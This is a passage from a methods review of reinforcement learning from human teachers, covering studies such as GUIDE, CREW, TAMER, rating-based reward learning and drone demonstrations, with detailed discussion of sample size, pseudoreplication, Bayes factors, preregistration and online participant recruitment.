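A teacher who can only press "good" or "bad" can't easily tell an agent that a move was slightly better than the last one. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) therefore used CREW's mouse window, where the pointer's position sets a value at every step. Because people take time to react, the system assigns each value to what the agent was doing one second earlier, or two seconds in a bowling game. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves and used the same ones for everyone.

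GUIDE then adds the teacher's value to the environment reward:

reward = teacher's value + environment reward

In the game Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze it can only partly see. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure, so every step earns the same reward until it first finds the treasure. Suppose the teacher uses a mouse to give feedback of 0.6 when the agent enters an unexplored corridor and −0.4 when it turns back into a dead end. Added to the step penalty, this makes the two steps worth −0.4 and −1.4, so the agent can learn to prefer the first before it ever reaches the treasure.

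DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns from these rewards with a discount factor γ of 0.99. At that setting, Knox and Stone's models of human feedback nearly always led their simulated car to fail. GUIDE's agents did learn, perhaps because each attempt lasted at most 15 seconds and every step lost the agent 1 point. An agent that wandered around collecting praise would gain only if the praise was worth more than 1 point per step.

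While the person teaches, a neural network learns to predict their feedback from the state and the action. After ten minutes, the network takes over and gives the agent feedback for another ten. Zhang and colleagues looked at the network's predictions for new runs and found them sensible. To show how much the network helped, they would also need to compare these agents with ones that spent the last ten minutes learning from the environment reward alone.

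Fifty adults who knew nothing about the algorithms took part, for $20 a session. They taught agents to play Find Treasure, one-on-one hide-and-seek and the bowling game. The researchers compared GUIDE with four alternatives:

- DDPG without a teacher.
- SAC, another standard algorithm, also without a teacher.
- A programmed teacher that rewarded exploring until the target came into view, then rewarded getting closer to it.
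- c-Deep TAMER, a modern version of TAMER that people taught with separate good and bad signals.

In the two maze games, GUIDE's agents had success rates up to 30% higher than DDPG's and reached DDPG's level in half the training time. Zhang and colleagues give the 30% figure while discussing the 15 teachers who did best on a set of cognitive tests, so it may not apply to all 50 teachers. With all 50, GUIDE's agents clearly beat DDPG, and beat c-Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

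Ten minutes of feedback from untrained people can therefore help an agent a great deal. But the study can't show that moving a mouse teaches an agent better than pressing buttons, because c-Deep TAMER also didn't use the environment reward or take later outcomes into account. A fairer test would use GUIDE's algorithm with both kinds of feedback.

### Which abilities went with better agents?

Before teaching, everyone took six short tests. In the CREW study by Zhang and colleagues, 50 people took the same tests before teaching c-Deep TAMER agents to play the same three games. The table shows where people with better test scores trained significantly better agents in that study.

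| Test | What people did | Where better scores went with better agents |
|---|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Lined up a ball with a target by eye | None reported |
| Reflex | Clicked when the screen changed colour | Hide-and-seek |
| Theory of behaviour | Watched a moving ball and predicted its position a second later | Find Treasure |
| Mental rotation | Found the shape that no rotation could match to another | Find Treasure and the total for all games |
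| Mental fitting | Found the piece that fitted another | Find Treasure and the total for all games |
| Spatial mapping | Watched an agent in a maze, then picked that maze from three | Left out, because nearly everyone did equally well |

The pattern was similar with GUIDE. Mental rotation and mental fitting were the best predictors of overall results, and teachers with quick reflexes tended to train better agents in hide-and-seek.

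The strength of these relationships is less clear. The CREW paper gives only their direction and statistical significance. The GUIDE paper gives a correlation of 7.522 between people's test ranking and their agents' performance, which is impossible because correlations lie between −1 and 1. If the paper's p-value of 0.001 is right and comes from all 50 people, the correlation was about 0.45, and the tests accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the agents' performance. That would be too weak to identify individual good teachers reliably.

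The tests may also have measured how hard people concentrated rather than the abilities they were named after, and people who concentrated hard on the puzzles may have done the same when teaching. In hide-and-seek, quick reflexes may have helped partly because GUIDE assumes the same one-second delay for everyone. If someone takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the system assigns their feedback to what the agent did half a second after the move they were judging. Setting the delay separately for each person might reduce the difference between teachers without changing anyone's ability.

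The CREW and GUIDE papers may describe the same 50 people. The papers share three authors, and CREW calls GUIDE concurrent work, but neither states whether the participants overlap. Bowling lessons lasted five minutes in the CREW study and apparently ten in the GUIDE study, so at least some sessions were probably separate. Still, counting 100 separate participants or treating the similar test results as an independent replication would be unsafe.

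### Robotics, gaming and the description of a task

Taylor and colleagues summarise three earlier studies of teachers' backgrounds. In one, people used a keyboard to teach a robot by demonstration, and those without robotics experience behaved significantly differently from roboticists. This affected the performance of some algorithms. Researchers who test a method on themselves or their colleagues could therefore choose the wrong algorithm for everyone else.

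In another study, 90 untrained participants flew a drone by remote control, and their gaming experience was related to how they flew it. This matters most for demonstrations, because someone who is clumsy with a controller may still recognise good flying and could give useful feedback. But experience doesn't always make a better teacher. In the Keepaway experiment, the teacher who knew the game best helped the agents least, although there were only three teachers.

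The third study found that people's stated interest in a robotics task was strongly related to their gender and to how researchers described the task. Interest affects who volunteers, even though it isn't the same as skill, so the wording of a recruitment notice could change who teaches the agent. A study that describes its task in only one way can't separate differences between men and women from the effect of that description.

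### Programmers as teachers

Comparing forms of help requires measuring the teacher's workload as well as what the agent learns. The usual measure of workload is the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland developed at a NASA research centre in the 1980s. After a task, people use it to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes using simulation to predict these scores before anyone attempts the task. This could help designers avoid tiring interfaces, but they would still need scores from real teachers to check the predictions.

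Rosenfeld, Taylor and Kraus (2017), in *Leveraging Human Knowledge in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, studied people who help an agent by writing code. With their method, a programmer tells a Q-learning agent which situations and actions are similar. After each move, the agent also updates the table entries for similar situations and actions, with smaller updates for less similar ones. If the step size is 0.1, an entry with a similarity of 0.5 is updated with a step of 0.05. On a soccer field, the agent can use what it learns in the top half to update the mirror-image positions in the bottom half.

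The more common method, state abstraction, merges situations so that they share one entry. Sixteen graduate students, all with some knowledge of reinforcement learning, used both methods on a simple soccer game. They had up to 45 minutes with each method, in sessions a week apart, and half the students started with each one.

| Help | Games won during training | Games won after training |
|---|---|---|
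| None | 60.8% | 72.5% |
| Similarities | 68.2% | 74.5% |
| State abstraction | 42.7% | 47.7% |

All 16 students produced a better agent with similarities than with abstraction. Abstraction made the average agent much worse than no help, probably because an agent can't learn to distinguish situations once someone has merged them. Four students chose similarities poorly, but this did less damage, and their agents won 56.9% of games during training and 61.5% afterwards.

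The NASA-TLX scores showed no significant difference, and Rosenfeld and colleagues say it would take far more participants to find one. The researchers could test each agent in thousands of games, but each student filled in only one questionnaire per method. A study can therefore be large enough to compare how well agents learn but far too small to compare how hard people found teaching them.

### Demonstrations, corrections and instructions

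*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways for people to demonstrate a task. Eleven people directed five simulated drones defending an airport from an intruder. In one condition, they controlled the drones throughout. In the other, they watched drones that had already learned the task and stepped in to correct them. New agents then learned from 500 demonstrations of one kind or the other.

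On the harder version of the task, agents that learned from corrections won more than 80% of the time after 1,000 episodes, while agents without help needed at least 3,500 to reach 80%. Corrections also worked significantly better than full human demonstrations or recordings of the trained drones alone, so the people's interventions added something that the trained drones lacked. However, the 1,000 episodes don't include the training those drones needed first.

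Islam and colleagues also report that people found correcting the drones less mentally demanding and less rushed than controlling all of them. This is unsurprising, because drones that already play well need attention only when something goes wrong. Correcting an untrained agent might be just as tiring as giving a full demonstration.

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) tested whether written instructions help people who teach by demonstration. Thirty-four people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, taught an agent to drive in a racing game. All of them gave demonstrations with a gamepad, and half could also write instructions, such as to stay in the middle of the road. A language model turned the instructions into rules for steering, accelerating and braking, and the demonstrations determined the numbers in the rules. The other half trained an ordinary neural network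 from demonstrations alone.

The two groups' agents were about equally fast on the track where people had taught them. The group with instructions used an average of 5,455 demonstrations, compared with 9,699 for the other group. These are presumably recorded steps, which at the game's 25 steps per second amount to about three and a half and six and a half minutes of driving. The agents taught by the group with instructions were significantly faster on new tracks, from awkward starting positions, and when the researchers added random errors to the controls.

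Teachers who wrote instructions spent an average of 36 minutes on the task, compared with 28 for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues measured usability instead of workload, and the two groups gave almost identical ratings. Instructions seem to have made better use of people's driving without shortening the lesson.

The language model's own knowledge of driving can't explain the whole benefit. When the researchers kept people's demonstrations but had the model write the rules without the demonstrators' instructions, the agents did worse. The system also had trouble with instructions that went beyond the demonstrations. If someone told the agent to go fast but drove slowly in the demonstration, the system treated that slow speed as fast.

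### Ratings and comparisons

Someone who chooses between two clips can't say that both are bad. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), White, Wu and colleagues therefore had people rate one clip at a time, on a scale such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a rating on a five-point scale can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Ratings carry less if people use only part of the scale or rate inconsistently. A comparison also requires the teacher to watch two clips instead of one.

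White and colleagues adjust for harsh and generous teachers by setting the boundaries between ratings so that the model puts the same number of clips in each category as the person did. They report that agents could learn better from people's ratings than from their comparisons, and that people found rating less demanding, less discouraging and less frustrating than comparing. This is some of the most direct evidence that one form of help can be better than another for both the agent and the teacher.

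The best number of rating categories to offer is less clear. In their simulations, a two-legged walking robot learned better with more categories, while a four-legged robot learned better with only two or three. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let people choose the number. Eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two simulated robot tasks, using from 4 to 12 categories. Some put only one clip in a category.

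Their algorithm copes with this by learning from the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted reward and compares the ranks with the ratings. Suppose a person rates three clips 0, 1 and 2, but the model ranks them 1, 0 and 2. The error is

[ (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² ] / 3 ≈ 0.67

Training reduces this error by changing the predicted rewards. With the same human ratings, this method produced significantly better agents than White and colleagues' method in both tasks. Differences between teachers can therefore matter less if the algorithm assumes less about how people use a rating scale.

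Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 out of 7 on the NASA-TLX. Mental demand and effort were both 2.29, and time pressure was 1.71. Giving ratings was evidently easy, but Kharyal and colleagues didn't have the same people try another form of help, so these scores can't show that it was easier than the alternatives.

The choice of questions can also change the teacher's workload, even when the form of help stays the same. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to compare routes for a robot carrying coffee across a table and for a delivery robot in a city. Their method keeps many guesses about what the person wants and plans the best route for each. It then shows the two routes whose comparison would best narrow down those guesses. It can also change the scene, such as by moving objects on the table, to make the comparison more informative.

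Each person answered six questions per task with CRED and with each of two other methods. One followed the robot's current best guess, with some random variation. The other showed random routes in random surroundings. The table gives medians. A reward match of 1 means the robot's learned reward corresponded perfectly to the goals the researchers had given participants.

| Questions | Reward match, coffee | Reward match, delivery | NASA-TLX workload | Ease of choosing (out of 7) |
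|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 6.0 |
| Random routes and surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.5 |
| Current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 | 2.33 | 5.0 |

In simulated delivery tasks, random routes were competitive with CRED, but they did significantly worse when tested with 25 people. Tung and colleagues note that the random routes didn't have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret. A simulated teacher can score any route, however strange, so this problem didn't appear in the simulation.

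The workload score of 1.83 for CRED is slightly lower than the 2.05 for ratings in the study by Kharyal and colleagues, but this doesn't show that comparisons are easier than ratings. The participants and tasks were different, and the researchers may have scored the questionnaire differently.

### Action advice or feedback?

Taylor and colleagues suggest that action advice may be most useful when an agent has many possible actions. Feedback may be better when the teacher can't quickly decide in detail what the agent should do and the environment rarely gives a reward.

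Advice on which action to take saves more tries, compared with feedback on actions already tried, when there are more actions to choose from. Suppose only one action is right in a given state, and the agent tries actions at random without repeating any that the teacher has marked as bad. It needs an average of 2.5 tries to find the right action among four, and 50.5 among 100. A teacher who knows the right action and has time to give advice can identify it immediately in either case.

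None of the studies in this section tests the suggestion directly, because none compares advice with feedback while varying the number of actions or the speed of the task. Islam and colleagues compared two ways of controlling drones, each with only two possible actions. The *CueLearner* comparison of directions with good-or-bad labels involved many possible actions, but its teachers were programs.

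GUIDE supports the second part of the suggestion, since feedback helped in fast games with few rewards. But the study didn't test action advice, which might have helped more. The suggestion also leads to no clear prediction for these games, because the agent could choose any point in the maze as its next destination, which favours advice, but had to choose quickly, which favours feedback.

Speed may matter less if the teacher can pause the game, as in the Frogger study by Burn and colleagues. Pausing made advice possible in a fast task, but it also interrupted the agent. A fair comparison of advice with feedback would need to count the time teachers spend with the game paused.

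## How should an experiment with human teachers be designed and analysed?

To compare action advice with feedback, a researcher could ask half the participants to advise an agent and the other half to praise or scold it, then see which group's agents do better. This comparison is difficult because teachers and agents change each other. Suppose two people each teach the dot in the maze, using the same "good" and "bad" keys. One praises an early left turn, so their dot keeps returning to the left-hand corridor. The other hesitates, and their dot goes right. After a few minutes, the two people are judging different moves by agents that have learned different things.

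If teachers are randomly assigned to methods, comparing the two groups' average scores is fair. But if one group does better, it is hard to tell whether its teachers gave better help or met easier situations. Scores also vary more, since an early mistake can lead an agent into situations where its teacher makes further mistakes. Researchers can accept this or use a design that limits it.

### Live teaching and fixed recordings

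In live teaching, each participant trains their own agent and sees it respond. Only this design can show how teachers adapt to the results of their own teaching. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) compared two methods by which a robot guides its teacher, with 26 people split between them. The researchers left out methods in which the robot starts learning only after the demonstrations end, because such a robot can't influence its teacher.

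An agent's score during a lesson can be misleading, so it helps to test the agent separately with learning turned off. In their Tetris experiments, Knox and colleagues copied what each agent had learned after every 80 moves and had the copy play 20 games, always making the move it rated highest. Some agents were programmed to misbehave during the lesson, and this test kept the misbehaviour out of their scores.

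The opposite approach is to show everyone the same recording. Cederborg and colleagues did this in their Pac-Man study because people judging live agents would have seen different moves, and some would by chance have seen more informative ones.

Showing people recordings hides the effect of their feedback from them, and the choice of recording can also affect the results. Hilpert and colleagues, who showed people clips of robots learning, added two patches of dirt to the cleaning task partly to make the robot's progress easier to see. That is sensible, but people may find it harder to judge a robot whose progress is less visible. Using several recordings at each level of skill would show how much the results depend on any one recording.

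### Yoked partners and a fixed second round

In a *yoked control*, a participant experiences events generated by another participant's behaviour. Knox and colleagues used one to study agents that misbehaved when their teachers stopped giving feedback. Comparing these agents only with well-behaved ones would not have shown whether people were responding to bad play in general or to bad play that began when they stopped giving feedback.

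They therefore paired each teacher with a partner and used the first teacher's record to set when the partner's agent was likely to misbehave. If the first teacher stopped giving feedback at move 50, the partner's agent became more likely to misbehave at move 50, whatever the partner was doing. The two agents had the same schedule of misbehaviour but didn't make the same moves, because each learned from its own teacher.

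Yoking means losing more data when people drop out. The researchers removed 13 people from these two groups for barely responding or stopping early, and had to remove their partners too.

A fourth design lets people teach in rounds but gives everyone the same agent in the second round. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this design with a robot arm that learns by copying demonstrations and corrections, without a reward. When a person corrects the robot, BlenDAgger blends the person's commands with the robot's own, whereas in an older method, HG-DAgger, the person takes over completely.

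Fourteen novices tried both methods with both the first-round and second-round robots, completing five trials in each of the four combinations. The researchers prepared the second-round robot in advance using corrections from experts, so every participant working on a given task used the same improved robot and nobody had to wait while it retrained.

The design can't show how a participant's own first round would have affected their second round, and here that effect could have been large. When the researchers later trained robots on the novices' HG-DAgger corrections, the robots' success rate at scooping almonds fell to 0%. In a true second round, those novices would have been correcting a robot that always failed.

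### 780 runs from 26 people

Experiments with learning agents can produce many more data points than participants. Cederborg and colleagues trained 30 agents on each of their 26 volunteers' feedback, or 780 in all. On the first test board, the scores had a standard deviation of 15.4. The paper gives their average a 95% confidence interval of ±1.08, which comes from

1.96 × 15.4 / √780 ≈ 1.08

This would be right if the 780 runs were independent, but each set of 30 shares a teacher. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, illustrates the mistake with height. Measuring ten unrelated people gives ten pieces of information about the population, while measuring one person ten times gives only one. The sample size is the number of *experimental units*, the smallest things a researcher can assign to different conditions. In a study of teachers, this is normally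 the number of teachers.

Ignoring the correlation between observations in the same group can produce many false findings. In one of Lazic's examples, two groups have ten observations each, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 37% of the time.

For Pac-Man, the worst case is that all the variation comes from differences between teachers. The 30 runs for each teacher would then be identical, leaving 26 independent scores:

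2.06 × 15.4 / √26 ≈ 6.2

The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.06 because 26 scores estimate the standard deviation less precisely. The true interval lies between these extremes, on what *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls a "sliding scale".

The oracle's results suggest where. All 100 of its runs used the same feedback, so their standard deviation of 10.1 reflects only luck in learning. If luck affected the human-taught agents equally, differences between teachers account for 15.4² − 10.1², or about 135, of a total variance of 237. This share, 57%, is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC). *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial*, a study of therapy for anxious children, gives the standard formula for how much such a correlation inflates the required sample:

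1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of measurements per person. For Pac-Man, this is 1 + 29 × 0.57, or about 17.5. The 780 runs are therefore worth about 45 independent ones, and the interval is about ±4.8. The table applies the same reasoning to both boards.

| | First test board | Second test board |
|---|---|---|
| People's lead over the oracle | 18 | 41 |
| Interval if all 780 runs are independent | ±1.1 | ±4.0 |
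| Rough estimate using the oracle's runs | ±4.8 | ±20 |
| Interval if all variation is between teachers | ±6.2 | ±23 |

People keep their lead over the oracle even in the worst case. More runs would hardly have made that lead more certain. On the first board, unlimited runs per teacher would narrow the estimated interval only from ±4.8 to ±4.7, while doubling the number of teachers would narrow it to ±3.3.

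The evidence that instructions affect feedback is weaker. The volunteers told that silence meant "could be better" outscored those told that it meant "good" by 12 points on one board and 39 on the other. But each group had only 13 people. The rough method gives intervals of about ±12 and ±39, and the worst case gives ±14 and ±44, so chance could plausibly explain the differences. Comparing each person's two sessions would be more precise because it removes lasting differences between people, but the published averages don't allow it.

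The oracle's interval leaves out variation between oracles, because all 100 runs used feedback from one winning policy. An oracle built from another winning policy might have done better or worse, so the study shows only that people beat this particular oracle. The researchers could have tested whether people beat oracles of this kind by building 26 of them from separate Q-learning runs.

### How many teachers are enough?

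The *power* of a study is its chance of finding a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They express the size of the difference as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For two separate groups and the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed is approximately

people per group = 16 / d²

Detecting a difference of d = 0.5, conventionally called medium, therefore requires about 64 people per group. Halving the difference would quadruple the number of people required. The table shows what studies of different sizes can detect with 80% power. Its last column gives the chance that a random person from the better group scores higher than a random person from the other.

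| People per group | Smallest detectable d | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 92% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 82% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 74% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 61% |

Even an experiment with ten people in each group, more than in most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues criticised, would reliably detect only differences so large that a researcher might notice them without statistics. Small studies are still appearing. *MILE* (2025), for example, used ten participants to test a way for robots to learn from human interventions.

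Sample sizes vary across related fields. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022) reports median sample sizes of 21 to 37 in several reviews of research on people and robots. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) found an average sample size of 164 in studies that compared how people respond to agents and to other people. Those studies addressed a different question, but they show that larger samples are practical when the task allows.

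Many researchers don't report whether their samples are large enough. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, checked 68 conference papers with experiments on people and robots and found that five reported a power calculation. They also calculate that an experiment with 30 people per group has only about a 48% chance of detecting a medium difference.

Having each person try both methods can reduce the numbers considerably. If r is the correlation between a person's two scores, the total needed is approximately

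people = 16 (1 − r) / d² + 2

For d = 0.5 and r = 0.5, this gives 34 people instead of 128. If r is 0.8, about 15 are enough. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts tried two ways of comparing robot behaviour, and the new interface led to 60.9% more reward on average. A study with ten people has 80% power only if the average difference is about as large as the standard deviation of people's individual differences. The result is promising, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

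The hardest part of the calculation is choosing d. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns against taking it from earlier publications. If 20 people try two conditions, the result is significant only when the observed d exceeds about 0.47. If journals publish only significant results, every published effect from studies of this size will exceed that value, even if the true effect is much smaller. Pilot studies are useful for testing a procedure but too small to estimate an effect. When no better estimate is available, Brysbaert suggests assuming d = 0.4, which requires 100 people per group.

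For more complicated designs, researchers can simulate thousands of data sets containing the expected effect and count how often their analysis finds it. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) calculated a sample size of 27 participants with a formula and 28 with a simulation, so the researchers recruited 32. The similar results support the calculation, but the formula used an effect size from closely related work, so Brysbaert's warning applies to it.

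Not every study needs this many people. Bartlett and colleagues exempt exploratory and descriptive research, such as asking a few teachers to think aloud. Large samples are also hard to justify when every session occupies a robot and an assistant for two hours. In that case, it may be better to run several small studies with different tasks and report each result as uncertain, since a precise answer about one task may not apply to another.

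### Averages, exclusions and good teachers

Even with enough participants, an average can hide large differences between agents. In the second Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, 23 of the 79 agents cleared at most one line per game near the end of training, while 47 cleared more than 100. Only two cleared between five and 20.

Suppose 20 agents in a group of 30 clear 300 lines each and the other ten clear none. The average is 200, but no agent scored close to that. If one more teacher succeeds, the average rises by 10, even though no agent has become better at advanced play. When results split like this, researchers should plot every agent's score and report both the average and the number that succeeded.

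Excluding unsuccessful teachers from the analysis can create a difference between groups. When Knox and colleagues looked for an effect of misbehaviour on feedback among good teachers, whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, they kept 36 of the 79 people. These included 16 of the 19 people with well-behaved agents but only ten of the 30 in each of the other two groups, partly because partners had to be excluded together.

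In every group, the teachers who remained after the selection gave more feedback than the full group had, so successful teachers seem to have given feedback more often. Because the selection was strictest in the groups with misbehaving agents, it could have raised those groups' average amount of feedback even if misbehaviour had no effect. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the selection biases comparisons of the agents' performance, but consider it justified for comparing feedback. It would be safer to select good teachers using a practice task before assigning anyone to a group.

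Dropouts raise the same problem. Before the main analysis, the researchers removed nine people from the yoked group, four from the group whose agents reacted to silence and two from the group with well-behaved agents. These numbers are too small to show that the agents' misbehaviour drove people away, but if it did, those who stayed were probably more patient than those who left.

Smith and colleagues excluded one participant for a better reason. They wanted novices, and this person had reported the highest possible level of robotics experience, which neither correction method could have changed.

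### Can a study show that two groups are alike?

A non-significant result may mean that two groups are alike or that the study was too small to detect a difference. A *Bayes factor* can help to tell these apart by comparing how well two hypotheses predict the data. If it favours "no difference" by four to one, the data are four times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative. Researchers often treat three to one as moderate evidence and ten to one as strong evidence.

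In the first Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, 57 people either knew they were teaching or thought they were judging a recording. The researchers calculated Bayes factors in favour of no difference between the groups of 4.28 for the agents' performance and 4.67 for the amount of feedback.

These numbers depend on the effect sizes assumed under the alternative hypothesis. Knox and colleagues used a version that assigns a 50% probability to differences larger than d = 1 in either direction. Few people would expect belief alone to have such a large effect, so this choice made it easier for the results to favour "no difference". Brysbaert describes a narrower default, with the 50% mark at about d = 0.71. Under that default, the same results would give Bayes factors of roughly 3.2 and 3.5, barely above the usual threshold.

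A sample of 57 people also limits how strong the evidence can be. Even if the two groups' averages had been identical, the Bayes factor could not have exceeded 5.0 with the original version or 3.7 with the narrower one. The 95% interval for the difference extends about half a standard deviation either way, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect.

Brysbaert calculates that if there is no difference between groups, a study needs 110 people per group for an 80% chance of finding evidence that favours no difference by three to one, and 1,200 per group for ten to one. Another method, the *equivalence test*, is used to check whether the data can rule out every difference large enough to matter. Ruling out differences larger than d = 0.2 requires about 430 people per group.

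A Bayes factor can also show that a study hasn't settled the question. Smith and colleagues treat values between one third and three as inconclusive. They found strong evidence that people worked faster with BlenDAgger, with a factor of 13.32. For workload the factor was 0.54, so 14 people were too few to show whether the method made correcting the robot easier. Smith and colleagues nonetheless conclude that BlenDAgger had no effect on people's perceptions. Only the ratings of smoothness, with a factor of 0.26, gave evidence against an effect.

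### Wording, order and luck

Small choices in the procedure can affect the results as much as the method under study, so the safest way to test an instruction is to change nothing else. In one experiment from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, all participants had the same training and judged the same kind of clips. Two groups saw questions worded to favour different ways of choosing, and a third saw a neutral question. Without the neutral group, a difference between the other two could have come from either wording.

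Other researchers also need the exact text to repeat a study, and Knox and colleagues put theirs online.

Order matters whenever people take part more than once, because they get better with practice and then get tired. Smith and colleagues varied which correction method came first. Varying the order works only if people can set aside what they learned the first time. Cederborg and colleagues always gave the open-ended instructions first, since volunteers who had heard what silence meant couldn't forget it. The change between a volunteer's first and second sessions could therefore reflect practice as well as the new instructions. They could have measured the effect of practice by having a third group repeat the task with the open-ended instructions.

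They did take care to make their two groups similar. During the warm-up, they recorded how well each person played, how much feedback they gave and how much of it was positive, then assigned each newcomer to the group that would keep the two groups closest on these measures. This is useful in a study of 26 people, because chance could easily put most of the skilled players in one group.

Luck also affects the agents. A program's random choices depend on a starting number called a *seed*, and the same data can produce a good agent with one seed and a poor one with another. Smith and colleagues retrained their robot with three seeds on a simulated coffee-making task. After three rounds, the average success rate was 27%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Retraining with different seeds shows how much results vary by chance for one set of corrections, but not how they would vary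 with corrections from other people.

A researcher can't rerun a live lesson with another seed, because the teacher would have responded differently to a different agent. Using the same list of seeds in each group at least ensures that neither group gets more favourable ones.

### What counts as a better result?

Cederborg and colleagues used an average over 1,000 games for Pac-Man, which gives a higher score to fast learning. For a robot that will work for years, the final level of skill may matter more, and the two measures can rank teachers differently.

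The conclusions also depend on what is held constant across the groups. In the study of ten experts, all but one gave more preferences with the new interface than with the old. An interface that collects more answers in the same time is useful, but that advantage doesn't show that each answer was more informative. The researchers examined that separately in a simulation that held the number of preferences constant.

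Some outcomes concern the teacher. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) asked people how well the agent did what they intended, how well it performed the task and how stressful it was to train. Sudden, jerky movements were a typical source of stress, and a score based only on reaching the destination would not reflect them. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning* tested whether people became better teachers. After teaching one task with the robot's guidance, they chose demonstrations for a similar task without guidance, and the researchers measured how well a robot learned from those demonstrations.

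With so many possible outcomes, researchers can easily find one that favours their method. *Crisis Ahead?* points out that five independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, have a 23% risk of producing at least one. Choosing among subgroups, exclusion rules and time periods adds to the risk.

Researchers *preregister* an experiment by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. The plan names the main outcome, the number of participants, the exclusions and the analysis. The researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results were predicted. With preregistration, the Tetris analysis of good teachers would have counted as an idea for the next experiment unless the researchers had specified the ten-line threshold in advance.

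### A plan for one study

An experiment could test whether action advice works better than good-or-bad feedback when an agent has many possible actions, as Taylor and colleagues suggested. The 47-square maze would be suitable if each action combined a direction with a distance of one to four squares, giving 16 actions.

1. **Practice.** Everyone reads the same introduction, steers the dot through a small maze and tries both kinds of message. Only then does the program assign people to advice or feedback, keeping the groups' practice scores similar. Anyone who leaves during practice can't make the groups different.
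2. **Teaching.** Each person teaches one live agent for ten minutes by the clock, including any time the game is paused. Nobody tries both methods, because someone who has already taught the maze knows the route. Both groups use the same learning algorithm, as far as the two kinds of message allow, and the same list of seeds.
3. **Main outcome.** The program stops the learning and starts the agent once from each of the 46 squares other than the goal. The score is the percentage of starts from which it reaches the goal within 30 moves.
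4. **Sample size.** The researchers decide that a difference of 15 percentage points would be worth knowing about. If scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, this is d = 0.5, and they need 64 people per group. If the standard deviation is 40, they need about 113. A pilot with ten people checks that the instructions make sense and that scores don't all fall at 0 or 100%.
5. **Exclusions.** Everyone who starts teaching counts. If someone leaves early, the program tests the agent as they left it.
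6. **Analysis.** Each teacher contributes one score. The researchers report the difference between the group averages with its 95% interval, plot all the scores and state how many agents succeeded from at least 90% of squares. NASA-TLX workload and the number of messages are secondary outcomes.

The researchers would publish this plan before the first session. With 64 people per group and a standard deviation of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would be about ±10.5 points. A difference near zero would rule out a 15-point advantage for either method, but not a 5-point one.

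If advice worked better, it might be because advice is more informative or because advised agents visit more useful squares. A third group could watch recordings of the advised agents and mark each move as good or bad, and new agents could learn from those marks. These judges would see the same moves as the advisers, so if advice still worked better, the reason couldn't be a difference in what the two groups saw. However, the judges' feedback wouldn't affect the moves they watched.

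The study still wouldn't show that the number of actions matters, because it has no version with only four actions. Adding a four-action maze would bring the number of groups to four, and the researchers would have to compare the advantage of advice in the two mazes. If that advantage were 15 points with 16 actions and zero with four, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 126 people per group, or roughly 500 in total.

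## Can data from online participants be trusted, and what are participants owed?

Few laboratories could find 500 teachers on their own campus. Many studies so far have used students and local volunteers, whom a researcher can supervise and knows are human, but most of them are young and educated. With online recruitment, the researcher never meets the participants and has to judge from a log of key presses whether each one was human and paying attention.

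### Where do participants come from?

Mechanical Turk is open to anyone with a small task to post, whereas Prolific specialises in research and keeps its own pool of participants. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts Prolific's active pool at about 102,000 people in the United States, 53,500 in the United Kingdom and 12,800 in Canada.

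Some of these people are very experienced. In the same study, 408 Prolific workers volunteered their records, which covered 712,930 submissions in just over three years, or about 1,750 each. Those who volunteered may be more active than most. Still, someone who has completed a thousand studies has probably seen every common attention check and may guess what the researcher hopes to find.

Where participants are recruited can also change the result. In the dog-training studies by Loftin and colleagues, volunteers were far more likely than Mechanical Turk workers to rely mostly on praise. A researcher who had recruited only one of these groups could easily have mistaken that group's habits for those of people in general.

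*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Companies with their own participants charged more than marketplaces that combine many suppliers, but they supplied better data and were cheapest once the researchers counted only data of acceptable quality. For example, each usable participant would cost $5 on a platform that charges $2 per person and provides 40% usable data, but $4.44 on one that charges $4 and provides 90%.

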